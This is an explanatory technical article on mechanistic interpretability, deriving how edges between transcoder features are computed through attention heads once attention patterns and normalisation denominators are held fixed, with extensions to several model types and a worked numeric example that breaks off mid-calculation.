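# Computing feature-to-feature edges through attention heads with the attention pattern held fixed

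## What are features, replacement models and attribution graphs?

An attribution graph is a diagram of how a transformer, the neural network behind most current language models, arrived at one output on one prompt. Its main nodes are features, units inside the network that become active for some recognisable reason. Its edges show how much one feature raised or lowered another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) studied the prompt "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of", which their 18-layer research model continued with "basketball" at 65% confidence. The features for Michael Jordan are active at the token (a word or piece of a word) "Jordan", but the model makes its prediction at "of", four words later.

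A feature in these graphs has its input and output at the same token position. Only attention heads carry information between positions in a transformer, so if the Jordan features affected anything at "of", they did so through attention. Heads are hard to trace through because the amount a head carries between two positions depends nonlinearly on the text. Ameisen and colleagues hold those amounts fixed at their values on the prompt. Each head then becomes a linear map, and each edge becomes a product of known vectors and matrices.

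### The residual stream and the attention head

A transformer starts by giving each token a vector, its embedding. A stack of layers then works on these vectors, and each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads running in parallel, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network with a nonlinearity in the middle. Neither part overwrites the vector at a position. Each computes something from it and adds the result back. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, called this running total the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write it out for layer $\ell$ as

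$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right),$$

where $h_0$ is the embedding and the other terms are what each attention module and each MLP has added so far.

Everything later depends on this being a sum. Suppose a component reads the stream by taking its dot product with a fixed vector. The dot product of a vector with a sum is the sum of the dot products, so the result splits exactly into one share for each earlier component. Before each attention module and each MLP, the model normalises the stream vector, partly by dividing it by a number computed from the whole vector. That division is not linear, but for a fixed input the divisor is a constant that one can record.

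An MLP applies the same function at each position separately, while an attention head moves information between positions. To determine where to take information from, the head computes a query vector at the destination position and a key vector at that position and every earlier one. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, and a softmax turns the results into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one. All the weights of one head on one prompt make up its attention pattern. To determine what to copy, the head applies a matrix to the residual stream at each source position. It then multiplies each result by the attention weight for that position and adds the total to the stream at the destination. For example, if a head at "of" had a weight of 0.8 on "Jordan", it would add 0.8 times the matrix's output for "Jordan" to the stream at "of".

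Interpretability researchers call the first part the QK circuit, after queries and keys, and the second the OV circuit, after the output and value matrices whose product does the copying. This division is convenient because the OV circuit is a matrix multiplication once the attention weights are given, so all the difficulty is in the QK circuit.

### Features and why transcoders supply them

MLP neurons are awkward units for a graph because a single neuron tends to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them must overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) surveys work on superposition and points out that neurons can also respond to unrelated things without it, if the features have separate directions that lie at an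 angle to the neuron axes. In both cases it makes sense to look for directions rather than study individual neurons.

Dictionary methods do this. They learn a large set of directions from recorded activations, under a penalty that leaves only a few of them active at any one token. The best-known of these methods, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild an activation vector from itself. A transcoder learns to rebuild MLP's *output* from its *input*. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it by two equations:

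$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\,x + b_{enc}), \qquad TC(x) = W_{dec}\,z + b_{dec}.$$

Here $x$ is the input to the MLP, the ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and $z$ lists the activations of all the features. Training minimises the squared difference between $TC(x)$ and the true MLP output, plus a penalty on the total activation. Dunefsky and colleagues gave their main transcoders 32 times as many features as the model has dimensions, or 24,576 per MLP in GPT-2 small.

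Each feature reads from the direction of its encoder vector, a row of $W_{enc}$, and writes in the direction of its decoder vector, a column of $W_{dec}$. The feature's pre-activation is the dot product of its encoder vector with $x$, plus a bias, and the feature is active if this value exceeds the threshold. An active feature adds its decoder vector, scaled by its activation, to the stream.

Transcoders are used instead of sparse autoencoders, which also have encoder and decoder vectors, because of the nonlinearity inside the MLP. When sparse autoencoder features are placed before and after an MLP, an earlier feature affects a later one through a very large number of neurons, each with its own threshold, and the size of the effect changes from input to input. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that matters, on one input, for some feature after the MLP.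 That result doesn't show whether English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature can fire on other inputs without affecting the later feature.

A transcoder replaces the whole MLP, including its nonlinearity. Leaving attention aside, a transcoder feature's output therefore reaches a later-layer feature at the same position directly through the residual stream. The strength of this connection is the dot product of the first feature's decoder vector and the second feature's encoder vector. It is the same on every input, while the first feature's activation varies.

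Transcoder features seem about as interpretable as sparse autoencoder features. Dunefsky and colleagues shuffled 50 of each from one layer of Pythia-410M, a small open model, and judged each feature without knowing which kind it was. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features interpretable. The samples were small and the researchers did the judging themselves, so this is only evidence of rough parity.

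Ameisen and colleagues use a variant called the cross-layer transcoder. Each feature still reads the stream at one layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of every later one. The reconstruction of an MLP's output is therefore a sum over features from its own layer and all earlier layers, and one training run fits all the layers together.

### From the replacement model to the graph

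Replacing every MLP in a model with transcoder features gives a replacement model. It is a rather poor copy of the original, because small reconstruction errors at each layer add up on the way to the output. The largest cross-layer transcoder that Ameisen and colleagues trained for their 18-layer model had 10 million features, and the replacement model using it had the same most likely next token as the original in 50% of test cases. The test excluded easy tokens, which the original predicts with at least 80% confidence, but as Barez and colleagues note, the model was small and the test sequences short.

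For work on a single prompt there is a way round this, the local replacement model. Run the original model on the prompt and record three things:

- the attention pattern of every head;
- every normalisation denominator;
- for each MLP at each position, the difference between its true output and the transcoder's reconstruction.

The local replacement model uses transcoder features in place of the MLPs. Attention patterns and normalization denominators are held constant at the values recorded from the original model. The recorded difference between each MLP's output and its transcoder's reconstruction is added back as a constant vector, called the error term.

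On the prompt it was built for, this model exactly reproduces every activation and output of the original. The residual stream at the first MLP matches the original, so the features take their true values, and the reconstruction plus the error term equals the true MLP output. The attention weights are the recorded ones, so the residual stream entering the next layer also matches, and the same argument applies to every later layer.

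The local model's exact agreement with the original model on the prompt is no evidence that the original computes its answer by the same steps. The agreement holds by construction, and it would hold even for a useless transcoder, because if no feature ever became active, the error terms would contain everything the features had failed to supply. Ameisen and colleagues make the same point, and compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate away from it.

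They also give an example of how the mechanisms might differ. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph built from ordinary one-layer transcoders contains a seven-step path of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them all into features at layer 1, which makes the graph much easier to read. But in the one-layer version, the Copenhagen features also activate a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other, and the cross-layer graph shows none of this. If the original model works that way, the cross-layer graph misrepresents it. Determining whether it does requires interventions on the original model.

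The attribution graph is a record of the local replacement model at work. It has four types of node:

- active features, one node for each feature at each position where it is active;
- the embeddings of the prompt's tokens;
- error nodes, which hold the error terms;
- output logits, the numbers from which the model computes its next-token probabilities.

Edges start at features, embeddings and error nodes, and end at features and logits. Each edge is a direct linear effect, and the edges into a feature add up to its pre-activation. In the basketball graph, one route leads from the tokens "plays" and "sport" to features that promote sports in general. Another leads from the Michael Jordan features to features about basketball, which have positive edges to the "basketball" logit and negative edges to the "football" logit. Some of the Michael Jordan features also have edges straight to the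 "basketball" logit, where attention heads carry the effect without passing through another feature.

Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because they are treated as constants. The graph therefore can't show what produced them, and what they represent is unknown. How much this matters varies a lot by prompt. When Ameisen and colleagues graphed a prompt in scrambled capitals that asked for malware, which the model refused, nearly all the nodes on the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and they could not trace the origin of the refusal features.

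The graphs are also big. Around a hundred features are active at each token, and even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Published diagrams show a pruned version. With the default settings, pruning cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and reduces the behaviour explained by about 20%.

### Notation

Let $i$ be the source feature, active at token position $p$, and $j$ the target feature, in a later layer at position $q$. Information in these models flows only forward through the text, so $p \le q$. All vectors are columns, so $e_j^\top d_i$ is the dot product of an encoder vector and a decoder vector.

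| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $a_i$ | activation of the source feature on this prompt |
| $d_i$ | decoder vector of the source feature ($d_i^{\ell}$ for its write to layer $\ell$, if it is a cross-layer feature) |
| $e_j$ | encoder vector of the target feature |
| $\alpha^h_{q,p}$ | attention weight: how much head $h$ at position $q$ takes from position $p$ |
| $W_{OV}^h$ | OV matrix of head $h$: the product of its output and value matrices |
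| $w_{i\to j}$ | edge weight: effect on the target's pre-activation per unit of source activation |
| $E_{i\to j} = a_i\,w_{i\to j}$ | edge: the whole effect on this prompt |

The papers use some of these terms differently. Dunefsky and colleagues call the softmax output the "attention score", while Barez and colleagues call it the "attention weight". Here, "attention score" means the query-key product before the softmax, and "attention weight" means the value after it. The distinction matters because the attention weight is what multiplies the OV matrix. Ameisen and colleagues use "edge weight" for the full product, including the activation. They write this product as $A$, and it is $E$ in the table. They also put the source position first when they index an attention weight, whereas $\alpha^h_{q,p}$ has the destination first.

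## Why does fixing the attention weights make a head linear?

Take one head $h$, and let $x_p$ be the residual stream vector at position $p$ as it enters the attention module. Leaving normalisation aside for the moment, the head's output at position $q$ is

$$o^h_q = \sum_{p \le q} \alpha^h_{q,p}\, W_{OV}^h\, x_p.$$

This looks linear already, since it is a weighted sum of vectors that all pass through the same matrix. But the weights depend on the same vectors:

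$$\alpha^h_{q,p} = \frac{\exp(s_{q,p})}{\sum_{p' \le q} \exp(s_{q,p'})}, \qquad s_{q,p} = \frac{(W_Q^h x_q)^\top (W_K^h x_p)}{\sqrt{d_h}}.$$

Here $s_{q,p}$ is the attention score, $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^h$ produce the query and the key, and $d_h$ is the dimension of those two vectors. The vector at a source position therefore affects the output both through what the head copies from that position and through the attention weights. Because every score appears in the softmax's denominator, a change at one source position also shifts the weights on all the others.

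For example, if the head at "of" in the basketball prompt could attend only to "Jordan" and "plays", with scores of 1.39 and 0, the softmax would turn these into weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Doubling the stream vectors at those two positions, while leaving the one at "of" unchanged, doubles the keys. The scores become 2.77 and 0, and the weights become 0.94 and 0.06. The contribution from "Jordan" grows to 2.35 times its old size, while the contribution from "plays" shrinks to 0.59 times. A linear map would double both contributions, which is what happens when the weights are held at 0.8 and 0.2.

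For tracing features, the more useful half of linearity is that sums split. The vector $x_p$ is a sum of the token's embedding, the decoder vectors of active features, error terms and the outputs of earlier heads. Call any one of these parts $u_p$ and the rest $v_p$. With the weights fixed,

$$\sum_p \alpha^h_{q,p} W_{OV}^h (u_p + v_p) = \sum_p \alpha^h_{q,p} W_{OV}^h u_p + \sum_p \alpha^h_{q,p} W_{OV}^h v_p,$$

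so each part has its own share of the head's output, and the shares add up to the whole. If the weights can move, no such split exists, because the effect of $u_p$ then depends on what else is in the stream.

### Mixing positions and mixing directions

The formula above gives one position at a time. For the whole prompt, stack the stream vectors into a matrix $X$ with one row per position, and let $A^h$ be the attention pattern, the square matrix whose entry in row $q$ and column $p$ is $\alpha^h_{q,p}$. Elhage and colleagues write the head as

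$$h(X) = (A^h \otimes W_{OV}^h)\, X,$$

where the symbol $\otimes$, a tensor product, means that the two matrices act on different sides of $X$. In ordinary matrix notation the right-hand side is $A^h X (W_{OV}^h)^\top$.

The two factors separate because the value matrix $W_V^h$ and the output matrix $W_O^h$ each act within a position, while the averaging between them works only across positions. The averaging can therefore be done before or after both matrices are applied, so the two matrices combine into $W_{OV}^h = W_O^h W_V^h$.

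The pattern $A^h$ combines rows. It can move a vector from "Jordan" to "of" or blend the vectors of several tokens, but it treats every coordinate of those vectors alike. The OV matrix mixes the coordinates within each vector, in the same way at every position. For example, it can turn a direction that stands for Michael Jordan into one that stands for basketball. The pattern changes with the prompt, while the OV matrix is fixed after training.

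The frozen head is a very restricted linear map. On a 100-token prompt in GPT-2 small, whose residual stream has 768 dimensions, a general linear map from all the stream vectors to all the outputs would need about 5.9 billion numbers. The frozen head needs 10,000 for the attention pattern and about 590,000 for the OV matrix. The OV matrix can be specified with even fewer, because everything the head copies passes through a 64-dimensional value vector.

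Elhage and colleagues compare a layer of such heads to a convolution, the operation in image networks that applies one weight matrix to the neighbour on the left, another to the neighbour on the right, and so on. A head that always attends to the previous token is exactly one term of a convolution. Other heads have a looser offset, such as "the previous verb", whose position depends on the text. Freezing the pattern fixes each offset at the position it had on this prompt.

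### Where the idea came from

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues introduced this step as a thought experiment called "freezing attention patterns". The model runs once while every head's attention pattern is recorded, then runs again with the recorded patterns in place of freshly computed ones. The researchers were studying small transformers with no MLPs, and they ignored normalisation, so in the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens. They wanted to explain what the model does given its attention patterns and, separately, why the patterns are what they are.

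Elhage and colleagues could not extend the method through an MLP, because its activation function is nonlinear, but they could extend it to the MLP's input. For a one-layer model, they wrote the pre-activation of an MLP neuron as a sum over heads, in which each term multiplies the token embedding, the OV matrix and the neuron's input weights. Replacing the embedding with a decoder vector and the input weights with an encoder vector gives the form of an edge between two features. Dunefsky and colleagues and Ameisen and colleagues both credit the freezing step to Elhage and colleagues, and transcoders let them repeat it at every layer. An earlier component can influence a head through the head's queries and keys as well as its values. Dunefsky and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out the influence through queries and keys, because it is very nonlinear. They keep the influence through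 values because they can use it to find what information the head takes from each token.

A second line of work came to the same operation for a different reason. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) wanted to measure how much each input token contributed to a classifier's output, with the contributions summing to that output, a property called conservation. A common method, Gradient × Input, multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to it. These products sum exactly to the output if the function is linear and has no constant term. Ali and colleagues proved that two components of transformers break conservation.

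In layer normalisation, increasing every input by 1% barely changes the output, because the division cancels the increase. Gradient × Input measures the response to exactly this kind of increase, so it assigns the inputs a total contribution close to zero, however much they mattered. In an attention head, the sum of the contributions is off by a term that depends on how the attention scores vary together with the source vectors.

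They addressed this by treating the attention weights and the normalisation denominators as constants when computing the explanation. They note that earlier work had done the same with the gates of LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network. They tested the method by adding or removing inputs in order of their supposed relevance, on tasks covering text sentiment, hate speech, digit images and molecules. It beat all the baselines, including plain Gradient × Input, on most tasks.

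The tests are a stronger argument for fixing the weights than the conservation proof. Fixing the weights makes the contributions add up, but it does so by assigning zero to anything that acted only by changing those weights. In the general case that Ali and colleagues analyse, the queries come from a separate sequence of tokens, and that entire sequence gets a relevance of zero. The tests show that this loses little when ranking input tokens for a classifier, but they don't show the same for edges between features inside a language model.

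Early implementations of their method also applied the new rules only inside the attention blocks and had none for the MLP's activation function, as *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) points out.

### Normalisation

The vector that a head receives is a normalised copy of the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight and adds a learned bias. Subtracting the mean is linear: it is multiplication by the fixed matrix $C = I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $d$ is the number of coordinates and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. With the learned weights in a diagonal matrix $G$ and the bias in a vector $b$,

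$$\text{LN}(x_p) = \frac{1}{\sigma_p}\, G\, C\, x_p + b.$$

The only nonlinear part is $\sigma_p$, a single number for each position. Elhage and colleagues explain that $G$ and $C$ can be folded into the matrix that follows them, so $W_{OV}^h$ becomes $W_{OV}^h G C$. The remaining factor, $1/\sigma_p$, comes from the recorded run, like the attention weight next to it in the formula. Many recent models use RMSNorm, a simpler variant without the centring $C$ or the bias $b$.

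Ameisen and colleagues record the denominator, while Dunefsky and colleagues estimate the factor by comparing the vector's length before and after normalisation. Both methods hold the denominator fixed, so they miss one effect of a feature that adds a large vector to the stream, which is that it raises $\sigma_p$ and so weakens everything else at that position. Routes through different layers are also scaled by different factors, which, as Elhage and colleagues mention, makes the routes' sizes hard to compare from the model's weights alone.

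Some models, such as Google's open Gemma 2 family, apply a second normalisation, using RMSNorm on the attention module's output before adding it to the stream. The denominator of this RMSNorm depends on the sum of all the heads' outputs at position $q$, so how much one head adds to the stream depends on what the other heads in the layer produced. Recording the denominator makes the heads' contributions separable again, because each head's output is then multiplied by the same known number. The learned weights of this second normalisation can be folded into the output side of the OV matrix.

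### Biases, gates, positions and shared matrices

In some models the value vector has a bias, so that it equals $W_V^h x_p + b_V^h$. Because the attention weights at each destination sum to one,

$$\sum_p \alpha^h_{q,p}\,(W_V^h x_p + b_V^h) = \sum_p \alpha^h_{q,p}\, W_V^h x_p + b_V^h.$$

Whatever the attention pattern, the value bias $b_V^h$ adds the constant vector $W_O^h b_V^h$ to the head's output at every position. The layer normalisation bias $b$ also contributes a constant vector. Strictly speaking, the frozen head is therefore affine (linear plus a constant). The constant does not come from any source feature and can be added to the target feature's bias.

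Some newer language models gate a head's output, multiplying it by numbers computed from the residual stream at the destination. The output is then a product of two quantities that both depend on the stream, so fixing the attention weights alone doesn't make it linear. Making it linear also requires recording and fixing the gate. If the gate acts on each coordinate of the averaged value vector, it becomes a diagonal matrix between $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, so the effective OV matrix varies with the destination position.

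Rotary position encoding, which most current language models use, needs no special treatment. It rotates each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position, so that their dot product reflects the distance between the two tokens, but it doesn't change the value vectors. It therefore affects the head only through $\alpha^h_{q,p}$, and the OV matrix is the same at any distance. Elhage and colleagues observe that under this scheme positional information does not enter the residual stream directly. GPT-2 instead adds a position vector to each token's embedding, and heads copy that vector along with everything else.

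Query-key normalisation, which rescales queries and keys to keep scores from growing too large, also happens before the softmax, as does Gemma 2's cap on attention scores. Both are nonlinear, but the recorded attention weights already include their effects, so there is no extra denominator to save.

In many models, several heads share one key matrix and one value matrix to save memory, which is called grouped-query attention. Each head still has its own queries, and therefore its own attention pattern, as well as its own block of the output matrix. If head $h$ belongs to group $g$, its OV matrix is $W_O^h W_V^g$. Heads in the same group read the same directions from the residual stream, but they can read from different positions and write in different directions.

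The Qwen-3 models, an open family from Alibaba, combine rotary encoding, query-key normalisation and shared value matrices. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) built graphs for five of them, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to find out whether a feature for a coming word such as "accountant" leads the model to write "an" instead of "a". Despite these extra components, they fixed only the attention patterns and the normalisation denominators, and treated feature activations as constants so that no effect would pass through an intermediate feature, while effects could still pass through the value and output matrices.

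### Models that handle images

The argument so far doesn't depend on the tokens being words. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026) applied the method to Gemma-3-4B-it, which answers questions about pictures, in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*. A separate vision encoder cuts the image into 4,096 patches and condenses them into 256 image tokens, which join the text tokens in a 34-layer language model. Yang and colleagues trained a transcoder for each MLP of the language model and fixed the attention patterns, the normalisation factors and the on-off states of the transcoders' ReLUs.

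Image tokens in this model can attend to one another in both directions, so the sum over $p \le q$ must also include later image tokens. The head is still linear once its attention weights are fixed, because the derivation doesn't depend on the order of the tokens.

The vision encoder is outside the graph, so Yang and colleagues use attention rollout to get some idea of which part of the picture an image token reflects. They average the patterns of the most focused heads in each of the encoder's last few layers, add an identity matrix to each average for the residual stream, and multiply the resulting matrices together. Rollout keeps the pattern factors and drops the OV matrices. It can therefore suggest where information came from, but it can't identify that information or give edges between features.

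The text-to-image model FLUX.1[schnell] is less like a language model. It is a diffusion transformer, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps, in this case four. Its first 19 blocks keep two residual streams, one for the prompt's tokens and one for patches of the image, each with its own weights. The streams interact only through attention, where every position can attend to every position in both streams. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) traced features through the first 16 of these blocks.

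FLUX also has modulation terms. From the current denoising step and a summary of the prompt, each block computes numbers that scale and shift the normalised stream, along with gates that multiply the output of the attention module and of the MLP. Unlike the gates described earlier, these don't depend on the residual stream. They are already constants once the prompt and the step are given. Mazur and colleagues held the following fixed for each graph:

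- the attention weights over both streams together;
- the LayerNorm denominators, with the centring left in as a linear operation;
- the scales, shifts and gates of the modulation, including those inside their transcoders, which also take the denoising step as an input;
- the transcoders' reconstruction errors, and a small correction for rounding differences in attention.

With two streams, a head has four OV matrices, because the value matrix depends on the source's stream and the output matrix depends on the destination's. An edge from a text feature to an image feature through one head uses the text stream's value matrix and the image stream's output matrix. Mazur and colleagues calculated these edges the same way as the others.

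The value bias's contribution is also no longer the same at every position. The attention weights still sum to one across both streams, but each stream has its own bias, so the contribution depends on how a position divides its weight between them. An image position that puts 0.3 of its weight on text and 0.7 on the image receives 0.3 of the text bias and 0.7 of the image bias. Mazur and colleagues calculate this weighted sum at each position and include it in the target feature's constant, along with the shifts and the other biases.

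They applied the same construction to two more image models. In FLUX.1[dev] the modulation also depends on a guidance setting, which they fix as well. In Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, 13 of the 24 blocks contain a second attention module for the image stream only, which adds another frozen linear term.

### What is exact and what is local

The frozen model matches the original on the prompt it was frozen on, so a target feature's incoming edges and its constant should add up to the recorded pre-activation. Mazur and colleagues use this equality to check their code and their pruning. In practice it holds only approximately, because they discard very small edges and the model runs in 16-bit arithmetic. These errors come from the implementation, not from freezing the model. Hanna and Ameisen accordingly call their direct effects exact, provided that attention patterns and denominators stay fixed.

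The frozen model correctly predicts the response to a change in the input or a feature only if the frozen values stay the same, and they rarely do. Editing a word makes the original model compute new scores and denominators at every later position. In FLUX, the modulation terms also change at each denoising step, so each step needs its own graph.

The frozen head responds differently from the real one even when the change is small. In the example with "Jordan" and "plays", a 1% increase in the two source vectors raises the contribution from "Jordan" by 1.28% in the real head and by 1% in the frozen one. The results differ because the real head's derivative includes a term for how the attention weights change.

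## How is the edge between two features computed through one head?

With the attention weights fixed, each feature makes a separate contribution to a head's output. The edge to a later feature is the dot product of that contribution with the later feature's encoder vector. Dunefsky and colleagues derive this formula by starting at the later feature and working back through the sums that make up the residual stream.

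Let $x'_q$ be the stream vector at position $q$ as it enters the target's MLP. The target's pre-activation is $e_j^\top x'_q$ plus a bias, and because the target is active, its ReLU passes this number on unchanged. One of the terms in $x'_q$ is the output of head $h$, so the head's share of the pre-activation is

$$e_j^\top o^h_q = \sum_{p \le q} \alpha^h_{q,p}\, e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, x_p.$$

Each term here belongs to one source position. The vector $x_p$ is itself a sum, to which the active feature $i$ contributed $a_i d_i$. Putting $a_i d_i$ in place of $x_p$ gives the edge, and dividing by the activation gives the edge weight:

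$$E_{i\to j} = a_i\,\alpha^h_{q,p}\, e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i, \qquad w_{i\to j} = \alpha^h_{q,p}\, e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, d_i.$$

This is the contribution through head $h$ alone. Other heads can link the same two features, and their contributions add to the total edge weight. If the two features are at the same position, the direct connection through the residual stream, $e_j^\top d_i$, also adds to it.

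The head must come after feature $i$ writes to the stream and before feature $j$ reads from it. In GPT-2, attention comes before the MLP in each layer, so the head can be in any layer after the source's, up to and including the target's own. The Pythia models run each layer's attention and MLP in parallel on the same input, so a head in the target's own layer adds its output too late to affect the target. If feature $i$ comes from a cross-layer transcoder, $d_i$ is the sum of its decoder vectors for all the layers before the head's.

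Normalisation adds two recorded factors to the product, $1/\sigma_p$ for the stream entering the head at the source position and the corresponding factor for the stream entering the target's MLP at the destination. Leaving them out shortens the formulas and doesn't affect the argument.

The edge weight is also a derivative, the rate at which the target's pre-activation changes with the source's activation when the attention weights stay constant. An edge is therefore an instance of Gradient × Input, as Dunefsky and colleagues point out. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) starts from the derivative form to study how image models recognise abstract ideas, such as anger from a picture of fire. It averages each feature's activation over all the patches of an image, so its edges can show that a fire feature contributed, but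 not which patch the contribution came from. In a graph for text, $p$ and $q$ keep that information.

### Reading the edge backward from the target

The product $e_j^\top W_{OV}^h d_i$ gives the same number whichever multiplication comes first. Multiplying from the right transforms the source's decoder vector into what the head writes at the destination. Multiplying from the left produces a vector that belongs at the source position:

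$$r = (W_{OV}^h)^\top e_j, \qquad E_{i\to j} = \alpha^h_{q,p}\; r^\top (a_i d_i).$$

Any vector $y$ in the stream at position $p$ contributes $\alpha^h_{q,p}\, r^\top y$ to the target through this head. In effect, $r$ is the target's encoder vector at position $p$. It can point in a very different direction from $e_j$, because the head changes the direction of the vectors it copies.

The backward reading takes less computation because it needs only one multiplication by the OV matrix, followed by one dot product per edge, while the forward reading needs a multiplication by that matrix for each active feature at the source position.

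The vector $r$ can also be used for what Dunefsky and colleagues call de-embedding. For an ordinary feature, they take the dot product of its encoder vector with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, which ranks tokens by how much each would directly contribute to the feature. For one layer-0 feature in GPT-2 small, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so the feature probably responds to Eastern European surnames. Using $r$ in place of the encoder vector ranks tokens by how much each would contribute from another position, if the head attended to that position.

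To trace further back, Dunefsky and colleagues repeat the calculation. They start with the target's encoder vector and compute the contribution of every earlier feature, head and embedding. They keep the largest few and give each a new vector to trace from. For a head, the new vector is $\alpha^h_{q,p}$ times the OV matrix's transpose times the current vector. For a feature, it is the feature's own encoder vector, scaled by how strongly its decoder vector matches the current vector. After several rounds, they merge the resulting chains into one graph, counting shared segments only once. Because the search keeps only the largest contributions, it can miss small ones that are important together.

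The researchers also tried the method on features whose meaning they didn't know. They picked a prompt that strongly activated a feature in the layer-8 transcoder of GPT-2 small, without looking at the text. They could see activations, edges and de-embeddings, but knew the tokens only by position. The feature was active at token 37, and edges at that position led back to layer-0 features for semicolons. Edges through attention heads led to a feature for years at token 36, another feature at token 35, and a feature for an opening bracket at token 31. The strongest prompt-independent connections into the feature at token 35 came from features for Eastern European and English surnames.

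From this the researchers guessed that the unknown feature responds to semicolons in citations. When they looked, the texts that activated it most included "(Poeck, 1969; Rinn, 1984)". The test provides some evidence because they had to commit to a guess before reading any of the text. However, they worked through only a small set of cases by hand, and layer-0 features tend to respond to single tokens, so their de-embeddings reveal much of the hidden text. Dunefsky and colleagues therefore ran six of their studies under a stricter rule that barred all prompt-specific information about layer-0 features.

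*Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Hosokawa, Kawakami and colleagues, 2025) applies the same method to a Pythia model trained further on lists of genes, ranked mainly by how active each gene is in a cell. The model predicts the type of cell. The paper traces a feature that is active on the colon at the end of the prompt. The prompt's 128 genes all come before the colon, so anything they contribute to the feature has to pass through attention heads.

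The strongest gene-related contributions came from VWF, PTPRB and SPARCL1, all associated with the cells that line blood vessels, which is the cell type the model had correctly predicted. But many other features in the circuit responded to the wording of the prompt or had no clear biological meaning. The transcoders were also only rough substitutes for the MLPs. Using them for every MLP raised the model's loss from 2.48 to 4.63, although removing the MLPs altogether raised it to 12.67.

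### The narrow channel inside a head

Splitting the OV matrix into its output and value matrices gives the edge weight another form:

$$w_{i\to j} = \alpha^h_{q,p}\,\big((W_O^h)^\top e_j\big)^\top \big(W_V^h d_i\big).$$

Both vectors in the large brackets have as many entries as the head's value vector, which is 64 in GPT-2 small. The value matrix therefore discards at least 704 of the stream's 768 dimensions. If a feature's decoder vector lies entirely in the discarded dimensions, its edge through this head is zero for every target, even if the feature is strongly active and the head puts all its attention on that token.

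The same limit applies from the target end. For every target feature, the backward vector $r$ lies in the 64-dimensional space that the value matrix reads, so the many thousands of features in this model's transcoders share that space.

Features can't all be at right angles in the head's 64-dimensional space. Two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.125 in magnitude in 64 dimensions, compared with about 0.04 in 768. Features are not random directions, and training may arrange them so that the important ones overlap little. Still, it is harder for two features to avoid overlapping once they are projected into the head's smaller space.

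### Embeddings, error terms and logits

The formula also works for the other nodes of an attribution graph if their vectors replace the features' vectors. In Ameisen and colleagues' scheme, each type of node has an output vector, used when the node is the source of an edge, and an input vector, used when it is the target.

| Node | Role | Vector at that end of the edge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature | source | $a_i d_i$ |
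| Token embedding | source | the embedding vector of the token at $p$ |
| Error node | source | the recorded error vector at $p$ |
| Feature | target | the encoder vector $e_j$ |
| Output logit | target | the unembedding vector $u_t$ of token $t$ |

Embeddings and error terms have no separate activation, because each enters the residual stream as a complete vector. For example, the edge from an error vector $\varepsilon_p$ to feature $j$ through one head is $\alpha^h_{q,p}\, e_j^\top W_{OV}^h\, \varepsilon_p$.

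A token's logit is the dot product of the final, normalised stream vector with the token's unembedding vector $u_t$, so $u_t$ replaces $e_j$ when the edge goes to a logit. The direct edges from Michael Jordan features to the "basketball" logit are sums of such effects. Adding the same number to every logit doesn't change the model's probabilities, so one can subtract the average unembedding vector from $u_t$ to make the edge measure how much a feature favours this token over the others.

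### A two-position example

Suppose the residual stream has two dimensions and there is one head, with no biases or normalisation. Its OV matrix and its attention weights at position 2 are

$$W_{OV} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 2 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \alpha_{2,1} = 0.75, \qquad \alpha_{2,2} = 0.25.$$

Feature $i$ is active at position 1 with $a_i = 4$ and $d_i = (1, 0)$. Feature $k$ is active at position 2 with $a_k = 2$ and $d_k = (0, 1)$. Nothing else is in the stream. The target $j$ is at position 2, after the head, and has encoder vector $e_j = (0.5, 1)$.

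Start with feature $i$. The OV matrix turns $(1, 0)$ into $(0, 2)$, and the dot product of that with $e_j$ is 2. Multiplying by the attention weight gives an edge weight of 1.5, and multiplying by the activation gives

$$E_{i\to j} = 4 \times 0.75 \times 2 = 6.$$

Feature $k$ is at the same position as the target, so it affects the target by two routes. The first is the residual stream. The dot product of $e_j$ and $d_k$ is 1, so this route contributes $2 \times 1 = 2$. The second is through the head, which also attends from position 2 to itself. The OV matrix turns $(0, 1)$ into $(1, 0)$, whose dot product with $e_j$ is 0.5, so this route contributes $2 \times 0.25 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. The edge from $k$ is the sum, 2.25.

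The two edges add up to 8.25, and running the model forward gives the same number. The stream vectors before the head are $(4, 0)$ at position 1 and $(0, 2)$ at position 2. The head's output at position 2 is

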